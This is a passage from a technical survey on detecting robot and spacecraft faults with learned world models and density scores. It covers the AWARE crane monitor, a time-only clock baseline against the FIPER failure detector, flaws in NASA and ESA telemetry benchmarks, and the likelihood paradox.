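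An average over all variables can also hide a fault in one of them. Suppose a robot has 20 variables with independent Gaussian errors, and one error reaches five standard deviations. The average absolute error rises by about 1.6 of its own standard deviations, whereas NIS rises by 3.8 of its own. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) reports this problem in a model car with socks on its rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out of control and lost about 20% of its reward. Its average prediction error barely changed, although the error in its turning speed had a clear peak.

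In that work, a deviation of more than three standard deviations from the recent average triggers retraining. A robot dog with a weakened leg learned to walk again in about four minutes. By then, its world model had learned the dynamics of the weakened leg, so the fault had become part of normal operation. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a monitor, Check-VLA, that avoids this by freezing the parameters of a separately trained world model.

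The variance a network predicts can itself serve as an alarm. Unlike a Kalman filter, a network calculates its variance from recent readings and actions, so it may become less certain when these are unfamiliar. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* tested this on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables. Predicted uncertainty classified 92% of runs correctly, against 88% for prediction error, though there were only 16 test runs. The proposed explanation is that prediction error can be small by luck even in an unfamiliar situation. However, uncertainty also rose during harmless failed attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data.

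Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, try to do without a threshold. They compare the model's full belief, based on both memory and reading, with three poorer ones, and raise an alarm when:

D(full ‖ memory only) + D(full ‖ reading only) > D(full ‖ neither)

In normal operation, memory and reading should agree, so each alone should come close to the full belief. In unchanged games and robot simulations, the method raised false alarms on at most about 1% of steps. But the right-hand side of the rule is still an implicit threshold. On the cart's 20-metre track, the rule raises an alarm at an innovation of about 0.76 m, which a healthy cart exceeds on 1.6% of steps. On a 200-metre track, a belief formed without memory or reading is more uncertain, so the alarm point rises to 1.02 m and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.13%,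 although the cart and its sensor are the same.

The method also flagged normal situations that the agent had not explored. In one game, the agent had always walked through a door in the same direction, so the back of the door counted as novel. Training on both sides of the door raised detection accuracy from 49% to 91%.

When engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a world model on those as well. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that reads industrial gauges. One model learned from successful inspections and another from known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. The system classifies a video that fits only the failure model as a known failure, and one that fits neither model as an anomaly. It distinguished successes, known failures and anomalies with more than 90%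 accuracy. Like the named fault modes of the rovers, the failure model helps the robot choose a response, such as moving its camera.

### AWARE: a score for the machine and a score for its movements

A large prediction error does not show whether a machine has changed or something has disturbed it. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) distinguish these causes in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. They designed AWARE to monitor machines from outside, because old equipment may lack sensors and security rules may forbid connecting to it. Their test machine was a crane with three motors, which turn the boom, raise it and wind the cable, while the load swings freely.

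AWARE describes the crane by seven hidden parameters: the strength and rotor inertia of each motor, and the mass of the load. Here a motor's strength means its maximum speed. All the training takes place in simulation:

1. Simulate the crane with random parameters, including motor strengths between 50% and 150% of normal.
2. Train an encoder to turn the true parameters into a list of numbers, z. Train the world model with it, so that z, the last 64 states and actions, and the current action together predict the next state as a mean and a variance.
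3. Train an estimator to work out z from the history alone, since nobody can read the true parameters off a working crane.
4. Train a decoder to turn z back into the seven parameters, so that engineers can see which one has changed.

On the real crane, ten normal runs serve as reference data. The parameter score measures how far the current estimate of z lies from its values in those runs. The prediction score does the same for the world model's errors, after dividing them by the predicted standard deviations and averaging over 20 steps, or one second. Both scores are Mahalanobis distances:

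E = √((v − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − m))

Here v is the current value, and m and C are its mean and covariance in the reference runs. This is the square root of the NIS formula, but the covariance comes from recordings instead of the model. AWARE raises an alarm when either score exceeds its own threshold.

Both scores are useful because each is more sensitive to a different kind of change. Suppose an estimator averages the cart's movement over 64 steps, and a separate score averages the absolute innovation over 20. When the wheels slip by 0.1 m per step, the estimated movement shifts by 4.9 of its standard deviations, but the average innovation rises by only 1.1. If someone knocks the cart 2 m along the track, the average innovation rises by 3.4 standard deviations and the estimated movement by only 1.5. The longer average reveals slipping because the change is small but persistent, and it dilutes a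 knock, which is large but brief.

When AWARE calculates the prediction score, it gives the world model the normal z from the reference runs instead of the current estimate. Otherwise, a weakened motor would change z, the model would predict the slower movement correctly, and the error would disappear. In one version of AWARE, using the current estimate lowered the average precision of the prediction score from 0.90 to 0.81. Using the normal z only partly prevents the model from adapting to the fault, because the model also receives the last 64 states, which contain evidence of the weak motor.

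### The crane experiment

Five people operated the crane in 240 runs, of which 80 were normal. In 40 runs, something struck the load or its cable. In the other 120, one motor ran at 75, 50, 25 or 0% of its normal speed, with ten runs for each motor and speed. The detector was counted as correct if it raised no alarm during a normal run, or at least one alarm while the anomaly was present in an anomalous run.

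The researchers measured every run in two ways. One used motion capture, motor sensors and the exact joystick positions. The other used only cameras, two of which tracked the operator's hands. They scored the monitor by average precision, which is the fraction of alarms that are correct, averaged as the alarm threshold is loosened to catch more of the anomalies. Random scores had an average precision of 0.17.

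| Monitor | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE, both scores | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| AWARE, prediction score only | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, parameter score only | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Robotic World Model, both scores | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent state-space model, prediction error | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Physics simulator, prediction error | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The best alternative, Robotic World Model, is an earlier network that the researchers adapted to estimate the same seven parameters directly. AWARE outperformed it slightly with good measurements and by 0.16, or 26% in relative terms, with cameras only. Camera noise enters each prediction error directly, so the prediction score lost nearly half of its average precision. The parameter score uses 64 steps of history, so much of the noise averages out. The physics simulator did worse than most of the learned models, even though the researchers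 had tuned it to the real crane.

The two scores detected different anomalies, much as they would on the cart. The parameter score detected most of the motors running at 75% and 50% of normal speed, which were within the range of the training simulations. Motors at 25% and stopped motors were both outside that range, so the score detected fewer of the stopped motors than of those at 25%, even though stopping is the worse fault. The prediction score worked better the slower the motors were, and it was much better than the parameter score at detecting collisions.

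AWARE also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases with cameras only, and in 93% with motion capture. The estimates took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle. AWARE was less accurate at estimating how badly the motor was weakened. With cameras only, its estimate of the motor's strength was off by 18 percentage points on average, which is large given that the tested speeds were 25 points apart.

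The experiment is good evidence that the two scores complement each other, but it covers only one crane. It also excluded runs with perception failures, such as a blocked camera or a load that left the field of view. A monitor that relies entirely on cameras will encounter such failures in practice, and the figure of 0.77 does not measure how well it would perform during them.

Operating conditions were also fixed. Beddow and colleagues warn that a harmless change, such as a mobile robot moving onto different terrain, could cause false alarms. For a crane, an ordinary change of load might cause them too, because the load's mass is one of the seven parameters. A heavier load should shift the parameter score even when every motor works properly. Engineers would need reference runs for each kind of load, or a score that ignores mass.

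The results do not show how well an operator could set the thresholds either. Average precision does not require choosing a threshold. For the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, the researchers chose thresholds using validation runs that included anomalies. AWARE scored 0.87 with motion capture and 0.68 with cameras only. An operator installing the system may have only normal runs. With ten normal runs for conformal calibration, the lowest false-alarm rate the operator could guarantee would be 1 in 11, or about 9% of normal runs.

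## How well do these monitors detect real failures?

AWARE's scores on the crane measure how well it separated normal runs from runs that the researchers had deliberately disturbed. An operator needs to know what share of real failures a monitor would catch, how soon, and with how many false alarms. Few published tests measure all three, and monitors that use no sensor data score highly on some popular ones.

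### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a record of when each fault began, made independently of the monitor. For example, an engineer could pour oil on the cart's track and note the time as the start of the slip. If the engineer instead marked the start afterwards, as the point where the innovations became large, any monitor based on innovations would seem to react at once.

If testers know when a failure began, they can measure the delay before the alarm. The CUSUM test took about 25 steps to detect the slipping wheels, and the single-step NIS test took about 170. If the slip causes a collision after 60 steps, the single-step alarm will usually come too late. An evaluation that accepts an alarm at any time would still count that alarm as a success.

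Testers should count false alarms per hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading means 3.6 false alarms an hour at one reading a second, but 180 at 50 readings a second.

The test should also include a trivial baseline, such as a fixed limit, random alarms or alarms triggered by a clock. If the baseline scores as well as the monitor, the test gives no evidence that the monitor's model is useful.

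One common scoring rule, point adjustment, counts every step of an anomaly as detected if the monitor raises at least one alarm during it. Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains ten faults of 100 steps each, and a monitor raises alarms at random on 1% of steps. The monitor has a 63% chance of raising an alarm during any given fault, so after point adjustment it appears to find 63% of the faulty steps, and 88% of the steps it flags appear to be faulty. Without the adjustment, the figures are 1% and 10%. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a detector for time series, drops point adjustment for this reason and warns that tuning the alarm threshold can also inflate scores.

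### A clock against a failure detector

FIPER, a robot failure detector by Römer and colleagues, combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for uncertain actions. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a clock that uses no sensor data. The clock's score is the number of steps since the run began, and its threshold is set using the same procedure and the same successful runs as FIPER's.

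They measured both by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: failed runs with an alarm, and successful runs without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks:

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
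| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The two methods differed most on PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Both raised an alarm on nearly every failed run, but FIPER also raised one on 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock.

The clock does well because successful runs end early. Suppose the cart has 50 steps to reach its loading point, and each run stops when the cart arrives. Of ten successful runs, nine end by step 25 and one takes all 50 steps. In ten failed runs the cart never arrives, so they all last 50 steps. A clock that raises an alarm at step 26 flags every failed run and only one successful run, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If the same 20 runs were all recorded to step 50, whether or not the cart had arrived, the same clock would flag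 all of them and its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested this mechanism on 816 new runs by GR00T N1.7, a neural network that controls robots. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run had the same length, and rose to 0.965 when they changed only the stopping rule so that runs ended at success.

They also derived the highest balanced accuracy that any rule based only on elapsed time can reach:

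½(1 + D)

Here D is the largest amount, at any step, by which the share of successful runs that have ended exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended. For the cart, D is 0.9, reached at step 25, which gives a limit of 0.95. Researchers can calculate this limit from the run lengths before they test any monitor. The limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of robot runs that Li and colleagues examined.

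The limit is what a clock could achieve with the best possible threshold, and a clock calibrated on successful runs may do much worse. On the stacking task, run lengths separated successes from failures almost perfectly, but the calibrated clock never raised an alarm because no test run lasted longer than its threshold.

Elapsed time is still legitimate evidence. If the cart nearly always arrives within 25 steps, a cart that is still travelling at step 40 deserves attention. But a timer is very simple, so a monitor with cameras and neural networks should be able to outperform it.

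### What the detector adds to the clock

Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for late alarms. An alarm at the start of a failed run earns full credit, an alarm halfway through the longest possible run earns half, and a missed failure earns nothing. The measure averages the mean credit over failed runs with the share of successful runs that had no alarm. In the cart example, the clock's alarm at step 26 earns 0.48 for each failure, so its time-weighted accuracy is (0.48 + 0.9)/2 = 0.69. Suppose a monitor with the same number of false alarms detects only eight of the ten failures, but does so at step 10. Its balanced accuracy is lower than the clock's, at 0.85, but its time-weighted accuracy is higher, at 0.77.

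FIPER did better on this measure. The clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on any task, and it scored clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel. However, a rule based only on time could have reached 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

A stricter check compares only runs that are still in progress at a given step. These have all lasted equally long, so the clock gives them the same score and its AUC is exactly 0.5. A quarter of the way through the longest run, FIPER's AUC was 0.547 on Sorting and 0.601 on Stacking, both better than chance. It was 0.669 on Pretzel, but that task had only 20 test runs. On PushT, FIPER did no better than chance at any point Li and colleagues checked. In the GR00T runs, a simpler score based on how far camera images were from those of successful runs had an AUC between 0.68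 and 0.76 among runs still in progress. The observations therefore contained some information about failure, though much less than the full-run scores suggested.

FIPER's own results were also slightly optimistic because its procedure selects the averaging window and threshold type based on their performance on the test runs. When Li and colleagues chose these settings on one half of the test runs and scored the other half, time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on Pretzel.

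These comparisons still do not measure how much warning a monitor gives. Each recorded run has a label for its final outcome but not for when it started to go wrong, so an alarm at step 10 could come well before the robot's mistake or just after it.

### Which of these monitors use a dynamic model?

FIPER does not predict the robot's next observation. It computes two scores, the first of which measures how unfamiliar the current observations are. For this it uses two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The copy is usually poor when an observation is unlike those in training. For the second score, FIPER samples many possible sequences of next actions and measures how much they differ, allowing for cases where several distinct plans would all work. The clock's success is therefore little evidence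 about monitors that do predict the next observation.

The same applies to most other methods in the audit. Sentinel, another robot monitor, checks whether successive action plans are consistent and uses vision-language models to assess whether a task is going well. The clock reached a balanced accuracy between 0.89 and 1.00 on Sentinel's recordings, and none of Sentinel's checks was clearly better. Li and colleagues also tested scores from a third system, SAFE, that measure how confident the robot's control network is in its outputs.

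Li and colleagues built one score from a learned dynamic model. Five neural networks predict how the robot's joints and gripper will move, based on their current state and the action taken. The score squares each prediction error and divides it by a variance that combines the predicted noise with the disagreement between the networks, so it closely resembles NIS. The test used 640 simulated runs of fixed length, so elapsed time alone could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

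A classifier that used this score predicted failure slightly better than one that used only the task, the elapsed time and the robot's recent motion (AUC gain 0.0099, 95% interval 0.0009 to 0.0183). Li and colleagues had decided in advance that a gain below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. A simple linear model did almost as well as the five networks.

This result is disappointing for predictive monitors, but it comes from one test of predicting whether the robot would eventually fail. A robot can fail while its joints move exactly as the model expects, for instance by closing its gripper beside an object. The dynamic model might do much better at detecting a weakened motor, as AWARE's did.

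### Faults added to recordings

Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, tested a dynamic model on the kind of mismatch it should detect best. The data were recorded PushT demonstrations, divided into 3.2-second windows. Each window contains the pusher's positions and the goal positions the controller sent it, ten times a second. Five neural networks learned to predict the next position from the current position and goal. The simplest score is the largest gap in the window between a recorded position and the networks' average prediction.

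In one study, Or compared 700 normal windows with 5,250 altered ones. Four kinds of alteration changed the positions by adding a smooth bump, delaying part of the movement, speeding it up or rotating it. The other two changed the goals by reversing the order of several or shifting them to one side.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.982 |
| Prediction error divided by the networks' disagreement | 0.972 |
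| Largest of three scores, including the one above | 0.957 |
| Disagreement between the networks | 0.828 |
| Unusual changes in position | 0.592 |

Dividing by the ensemble's disagreement slightly reduced performance, although NIS relies on a similar division. Disagreement alone had an AUC of 0.828, so the networks probably disagreed more on altered windows, and dividing by this larger number would have lowered those windows' scores. Ensemble disagreement also differs from the variance in a Kalman filter, which describes how large errors should be in normal operation. Taking the largest of several scores reduced performance further, because an ordinary window could get a high score from any one of them.

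The result shows that a dynamic model can detect a broken relation between commands and movements, even when the movements look ordinary on their own. When an alteration changed only the goals, the recorded positions stayed the same, so a score based on positions alone could not detect it. Synthetic faults also have a known start, size and type, so testers can see which ones a monitor misses. In Or's test, a combined score flagged small bumps, speed changes and rotations less often than altered goals.

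But every alteration changed only the positions or only the goals. Or points out that this design favours prediction error. In a real failure, the pusher might follow its goals perfectly but miss the block. The prediction error would then stay small, because the model does not include the block's position. The AUC of 0.982 can't be compared with the clock's 0.971 or FIPER's 0.712 on the same task, because those figures measure how well each method separated failed runs from successful ones.

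The high share of altered windows, 88%, also raises average precision. The score for unusual changes in position was not much better than guessing by AUC, but its average precision was 0.901, compared with about 0.88 for random scores.

A monitor with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. Or's suggested threshold is the 571st-lowest of 600 scores from normal windows, so 29 of those windows exceed it. At that rate, a monitor checking consecutive windows would raise about 54 false alarms an hour. The study does not measure the rate on new windows.

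### Neural forecasts at NASA

Spacecraft offer a harder test because their operators record real faults over many years. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) used NASA's incident reports to find 105 anomalies in data from the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover. For each telemetry channel, the stream of values from one sensor or subsystem, they trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next value from the channel's past values and the commands sent to the spacecraft.

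The monitor smooths the prediction errors and then looks for a threshold that separates a few large ones from the rest. It tries thresholds between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the average error. For each, it calculates how much the mean and standard deviation would fall without the errors above the threshold, then divides by a penalty that grows with the number of those errors and the number of separate alarms they would raise. It picks the threshold with the highest result. This method sensibly doesn't assume that the errors are Gaussian, since a statistical test rejected a Gaussian distribution for every set of smoothed errors.

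A pruning step then cancels alarms that barely stand out. Suppose two alarms have peak errors of 1.40 and 1.07, and the largest error outside any alarm is 0.99. The drop from 1.40 to 1.07 is 24%, above the required 13%, so the first alarm stays. The drop from 1.07 to 0.99 is 7%, so the monitor cancels the second. Pruning raised precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from 48.9% to 87.5%. Recall, the share of anomalies found, fell only from 84.8% to 80.0%. The monitor found 90% of the anomalies that stood out by their values alone and 69% of those that were unusual only in context.

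Hundman and colleagues warned that this precision was too optimistic, because they had tested only channels that contained an anomaly, and only about five days of data around each one. Even so, the figures imply ten false alarms in roughly 298 channel-days of SMAP data. At that rate, the 700 channels in their pilot system would produce about 23 false alarms a day. The pilot found several confirmed anomalies after it began in October 2017, but false alarms were a major obstacle to its wider use, since engineers could lose interest after investigating just a couple of them.

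Researchers later used the NASA recordings as a standard test for new methods. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections from NASA, Yahoo, Numenta and others. They concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion, and that most of the recordings had at least one of four flaws. Some recordings had anomalies so obvious that trivial methods could find them, some had far too many anomalies, some had wrong labels, and some had the anomaly near the end, as happens when engineers record a machine until it breaks.

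*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) notes that a method can improve its score on data with that last flaw by guessing that the last time steps are anomalous. The same shortcut works in the robot tests. The survey adds that some bias of this kind may be unavoidable, since most systems work normally before they fail.

### The European Space Agency's benchmark

Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid these flaws in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*. Their benchmark covers 14 years of one mission and 3.5 years of another, with more than 700 million values from each. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the anomalies, which occur throughout the recordings and make up less than 2% of the data.

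The labelled events also include "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and resets, which look unusual but are part of normal operation. Mission 2 has 613 of these and 31 anomalies, so a monitor could detect 95% of the mission's labelled events without finding any anomalies. None of the algorithms Kotowski and colleagues tested could accurately pick out the nine anomalies in the Mission 2 test data.

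The main measure combines precision P and recall R, and gives more weight to precision because false alarms waste engineers' time:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The benchmark's score counts whole events, so a monitor detects an anomaly if its alarm overlaps any part of it. Without a correction, one alarm that lasted the entire mission would overlap every event and score a perfect 1. The benchmark therefore multiplies precision by the share of normal samples that the monitor leaves unflagged, which reduces the score of the mission-long alarm to zero.

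The benchmark also scores when alarms start. On a small group of Mission 1 channels, an adapted version of NASA's method usually raised its alarms before the labelled onset, partly because it smooths the prediction errors. The benchmark penalizes these early alarms because an alarm that starts long before a fault may be a false one that happened to last until the fault began.

| Method | Channels | Mission 1, F₀.₅ | Mission 2, F₀.₅ |
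|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm beyond five standard deviations | small group | 0.253 | 0.075 |
| NASA's method, adapted, with pruning | small group | 0.786 | 0.842 |
| Alarm beyond five standard deviations | all | 0.003 | 0.241 |
| NASA's method, adapted, with pruning | all | 0.061 | 0.071 |

When Kotowski and colleagues used all the channels, the neural forecasts did badly on both missions, and a simple limit did better than everything else they tried on Mission 2. More channels give more opportunities for false alarms. If each channel independently had a false alarm on one day in 100, there would be at least one false alarm on 6% of days with six channels and on 44% of days with the 58 channels monitored in Mission 1.

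Newer methods have done much better. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry to a public competition based on Mission 1. The entry came first with 0.931 on the part of the test data that competitors could use to check their scores, and third with 0.853 on the hidden part. It learns from labelled anomalies, including their typical shapes, so it has no model of normal operation in the sense used here. The competition also counted flagging rare nominal events as correct detections.

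Other recent scores are harder to interpret. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% accuracy for a neural network that found only 1% of the anomalies in a small group of channels. The paper's formula for accuracy ignores normal data that was correctly left unflagged, so accuracy could never be higher than recall, the share of anomalies found. The reported figure must therefore include that normal data, which makes it a poor measure of detection.

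*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how well a monitor works without labelled anomalies. The system trains on one month of data, monitors the next month and then retrains. It scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Kotowski and colleagues trained on the first half of each mission and tested on the second.

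For Mission 1, the system uses a neural network to compress and reconstruct sequences of 64 readings, and treats a poor reconstruction as abnormal. For Mission 2, it groups normal readings into clusters and measures how far new readings lie from them. Neither detector predicts the next reading. Alcarria and colleagues chose these designs after analysing both missions in full, which an operator could not do in advance. They suggest that a new mission could start with generic detectors until there is enough data to choose a design.

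On Mission 1, the system found 41% of events with 85% precision. On Mission 2, it found 62% with 72% precision, but it also flagged about 20% of the normal samples, equivalent to nearly five hours a day. Merging alarms less than six hours apart may explain part of this. Merging spares engineers repeated alerts but can mark the normal period between two alarms as abnormal.

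## Why can an accurate model find an anomaly more probable than normal data?

Most of the monitors described so far assume that anomalies are less probable than normal data. For continuous data, a model gives a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. A region can have a very high density and still be so small that data almost never fall in it. An anomaly in such a region looks more probable than normal data, even if the model is exactly right.

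### The likelihood paradox

Researchers first noticed the problem in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, which turns each image into Gaussian noise by reversible steps, so engineers can calculate the image's exact density. The researchers then tested Glow on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

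A lower average surprise per pixel value, measured in bits, means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so a typical house-number image had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and when they used two other kinds of network. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers. None of the images that the CIFAR-10 model generated looked like house numbers, even though it gave house numbers a higher density than photographs. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox because "likelihood" is their usual name for the density that a model assigns to data.

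Newer image models have the same problem. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a more recent type, the Diffusion Transformer, can fail catastrophically at detecting unfamiliar images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the problem as a limit on the reliability of density scores, and tests whole batches of data instead.

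### The typical set

In a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, the density is highest where there are almost no data. Consider a point whose 1,000 coordinates are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Its squared length, the sum of the squared coordinates, averages 1,000 and falls between 914 and 1,090 for 95% of such points. The origin, where every coordinate is zero, has a density e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical point, but a sample has almost no chance of landing near it.

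This is because there is so little space near the origin. At half the typical distance, the density is e³⁷⁵ (about 10¹⁶³) times as high, but the volume is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times smaller. Samples are therefore about 10¹³⁸ times rarer there.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether data belong to this set. A sequence of N observations is typical if its average surprise is close to the entropy H, the average surprise that the model expects:

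| −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

Here ε is the tolerance. The test is two-sided, so it rejects data that are too probable as well as data that are too improbable.

### A run of zeros

The cart's innovations behave like the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, because dividing each of 1,000 healthy innovations by its expected standard deviation, 0.32 m, gives 1,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers. The squared length of the vector they form is the sum of the NIS values. The sequence with the highest probability density is therefore 1,000 innovations of exactly zero.

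A healthy sensor would never produce that sequence, because its readings always contain some noise, but the software error that feeds the filter's predictions back to it would. A position sensor that freezes while the cart is parked has nearly the same effect, since it repeats one value and the filter's estimate soon settles on it. (If the cart were moving, a frozen sensor would produce large innovations instead.)

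For a Gaussian, the typicality test is the same as the windowed NIS test with upper and lower limits. With a 20-step window and a lower limit of 8.3, it would detect the software error after about 12 steps on average.

The two-sided test still misses any sequence that has an abnormal pattern but a typical total. If every innovation is exactly +0.32 m, each has an NIS of 1, and the total over 1,000 steps is 1,000, the expected value. A test of the mean innovation would catch this sequence. If the innovations alternate between +0.32 and −0.32 m, their mean and variance are both correct, and only a test for correlation would catch the anomaly.

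Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give a more general version of this example, a sequence that repeats the same two values. They detect it with the Box–Pierce statistic:

Q = d Σ ρₗ²

Here d is the length of the sequence and ρₗ is the correlation between values l steps apart. With the first two correlations, Q would be about 2 on average for healthy innovations, but it is about 2,000 for the alternating sequence.

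### The choice of coordinates

A more basic objection applies even in one dimension. Suppose that healthy carts travel at speeds v between 0.5 and 2 m/s, with density 0.72/v. One engineer records the speed, and another records the time per metre, which is 1/v. The two records contain exactly the same information. When a reversible function f converts a quantity x into z = f(x), the density changes as follows:

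p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The slope f′ appears because the density falls where the function spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together. For the cart, this reverses the ranking:

| Quantity recorded | Density at 0.5 m/s | Density at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Time per metre | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Logarithm of speed | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If each engineer flags the 5% of healthy journeys with the lowest density, the first flags speeds above 1.87 m/s and the second flags speeds below 0.54 m/s. Both have a perfect model and the intended false-alarm rate, but they never flag the same journey. An engineer who records the logarithm of speed has no basis for flagging any journey, because the density is the same everywhere.

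Le Lan and Dinh (2021) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this problem is general. Under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. It can even make the density uniform, which makes every point equally typical, so the typicality test does not solve the problem.

Requiring normal data to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help either. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

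They argue that, with unlimited data, the choice of coordinates should not affect which events count as anomalies. An engineer could answer that some coordinates are better than others. For the cart, position in metres is a natural choice because the sensor's errors have the same spread everywhere on the track. That is a good reason to use metres, but it comes from knowledge of the sensor, not from the density.

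The Kalman filter's alarm rule withstands the objection in a similar way. "The reading is more than a metre from the prediction" describes the same event, with the same probability, in any coordinates. Many other sets of readings have that probability too, but engineers set the alarm for large differences between reading and prediction because they expect faults to cause them.

### Explanations from entropy and geometry

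Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the paradox by the variety within each set of data. Let P be the distribution of normal data and Q the distribution of anomalies. Under a perfect model of P, the average log density is −H(P) for normal data and −D(Q ‖ P) − H(Q) for anomalies, where D is the KL divergence. Anomalies therefore have the higher average when:

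H(P) − H(Q) > D(Q ‖ P)

For an accurate model to find anomalies more probable on average, their entropy must be lower than that of normal data by more than their divergence from it. Suppose a fault halves the standard deviation of the cart's innovations. The entropy falls by 0.693 per reading and the divergence is 0.318, so the average log density rises by 0.375. Over 1,000 readings, this gives a factor of e³⁷⁵, the same as at half the typical distance.

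*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. Kim and Yoon added random noise to the images of house numbers, which raises their entropy, and tested them on Glow. With a noise standard deviation of just over 0.01, the AUC rose from a very low value to nearly 1. They cite earlier work as evidence against the alternative explanation that noise helps by making the images less like the training data. In that work, replacing images with a constant colour, also a severe distortion, made the paradox worse.

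They then built a detector that adds more noise to images that a separate network rates as unlike the normal ones. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the separate network alone recognises unfamiliar images, and the density only measures how much noise the detector added.

The entropy explanation assumes that normal and anomalous data overlap. If a house number could never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, D(Q ‖ P) would be infinite and a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poorly fitting models may be part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even slight noise in the photographs makes every image possible, but a possible image can still have an extremely low density, so the noise does not explain why models give house numbers such high densities.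 For images, poor fit is probably part of the cause.

Kamkari and colleagues describe how a model can be wrong in this way and still fit its training data almost perfectly. Suppose healthy readings have a standard deviation of 1 m, and a model reproduces their distribution but also puts one-millionth of its probability into a distant spike with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸ m. The density at the top of the spike is 100 times the highest density of healthy readings, but only about one in a million samples from the model would fall in the spike. The spike raises the average surprise of the training data by only about 0.000001, so removing it would barely reduce the training loss.

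In images, the spike corresponds to a thin region where data can vary in only a few directions. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the number of those directions, called the local intrinsic dimension, and accept an image as normal only if both its density and this dimension are high. Their explanation assumes that normal and anomalous images do not overlap. It also applies only to anomalies simpler than normal data, which fits the one-way pattern that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

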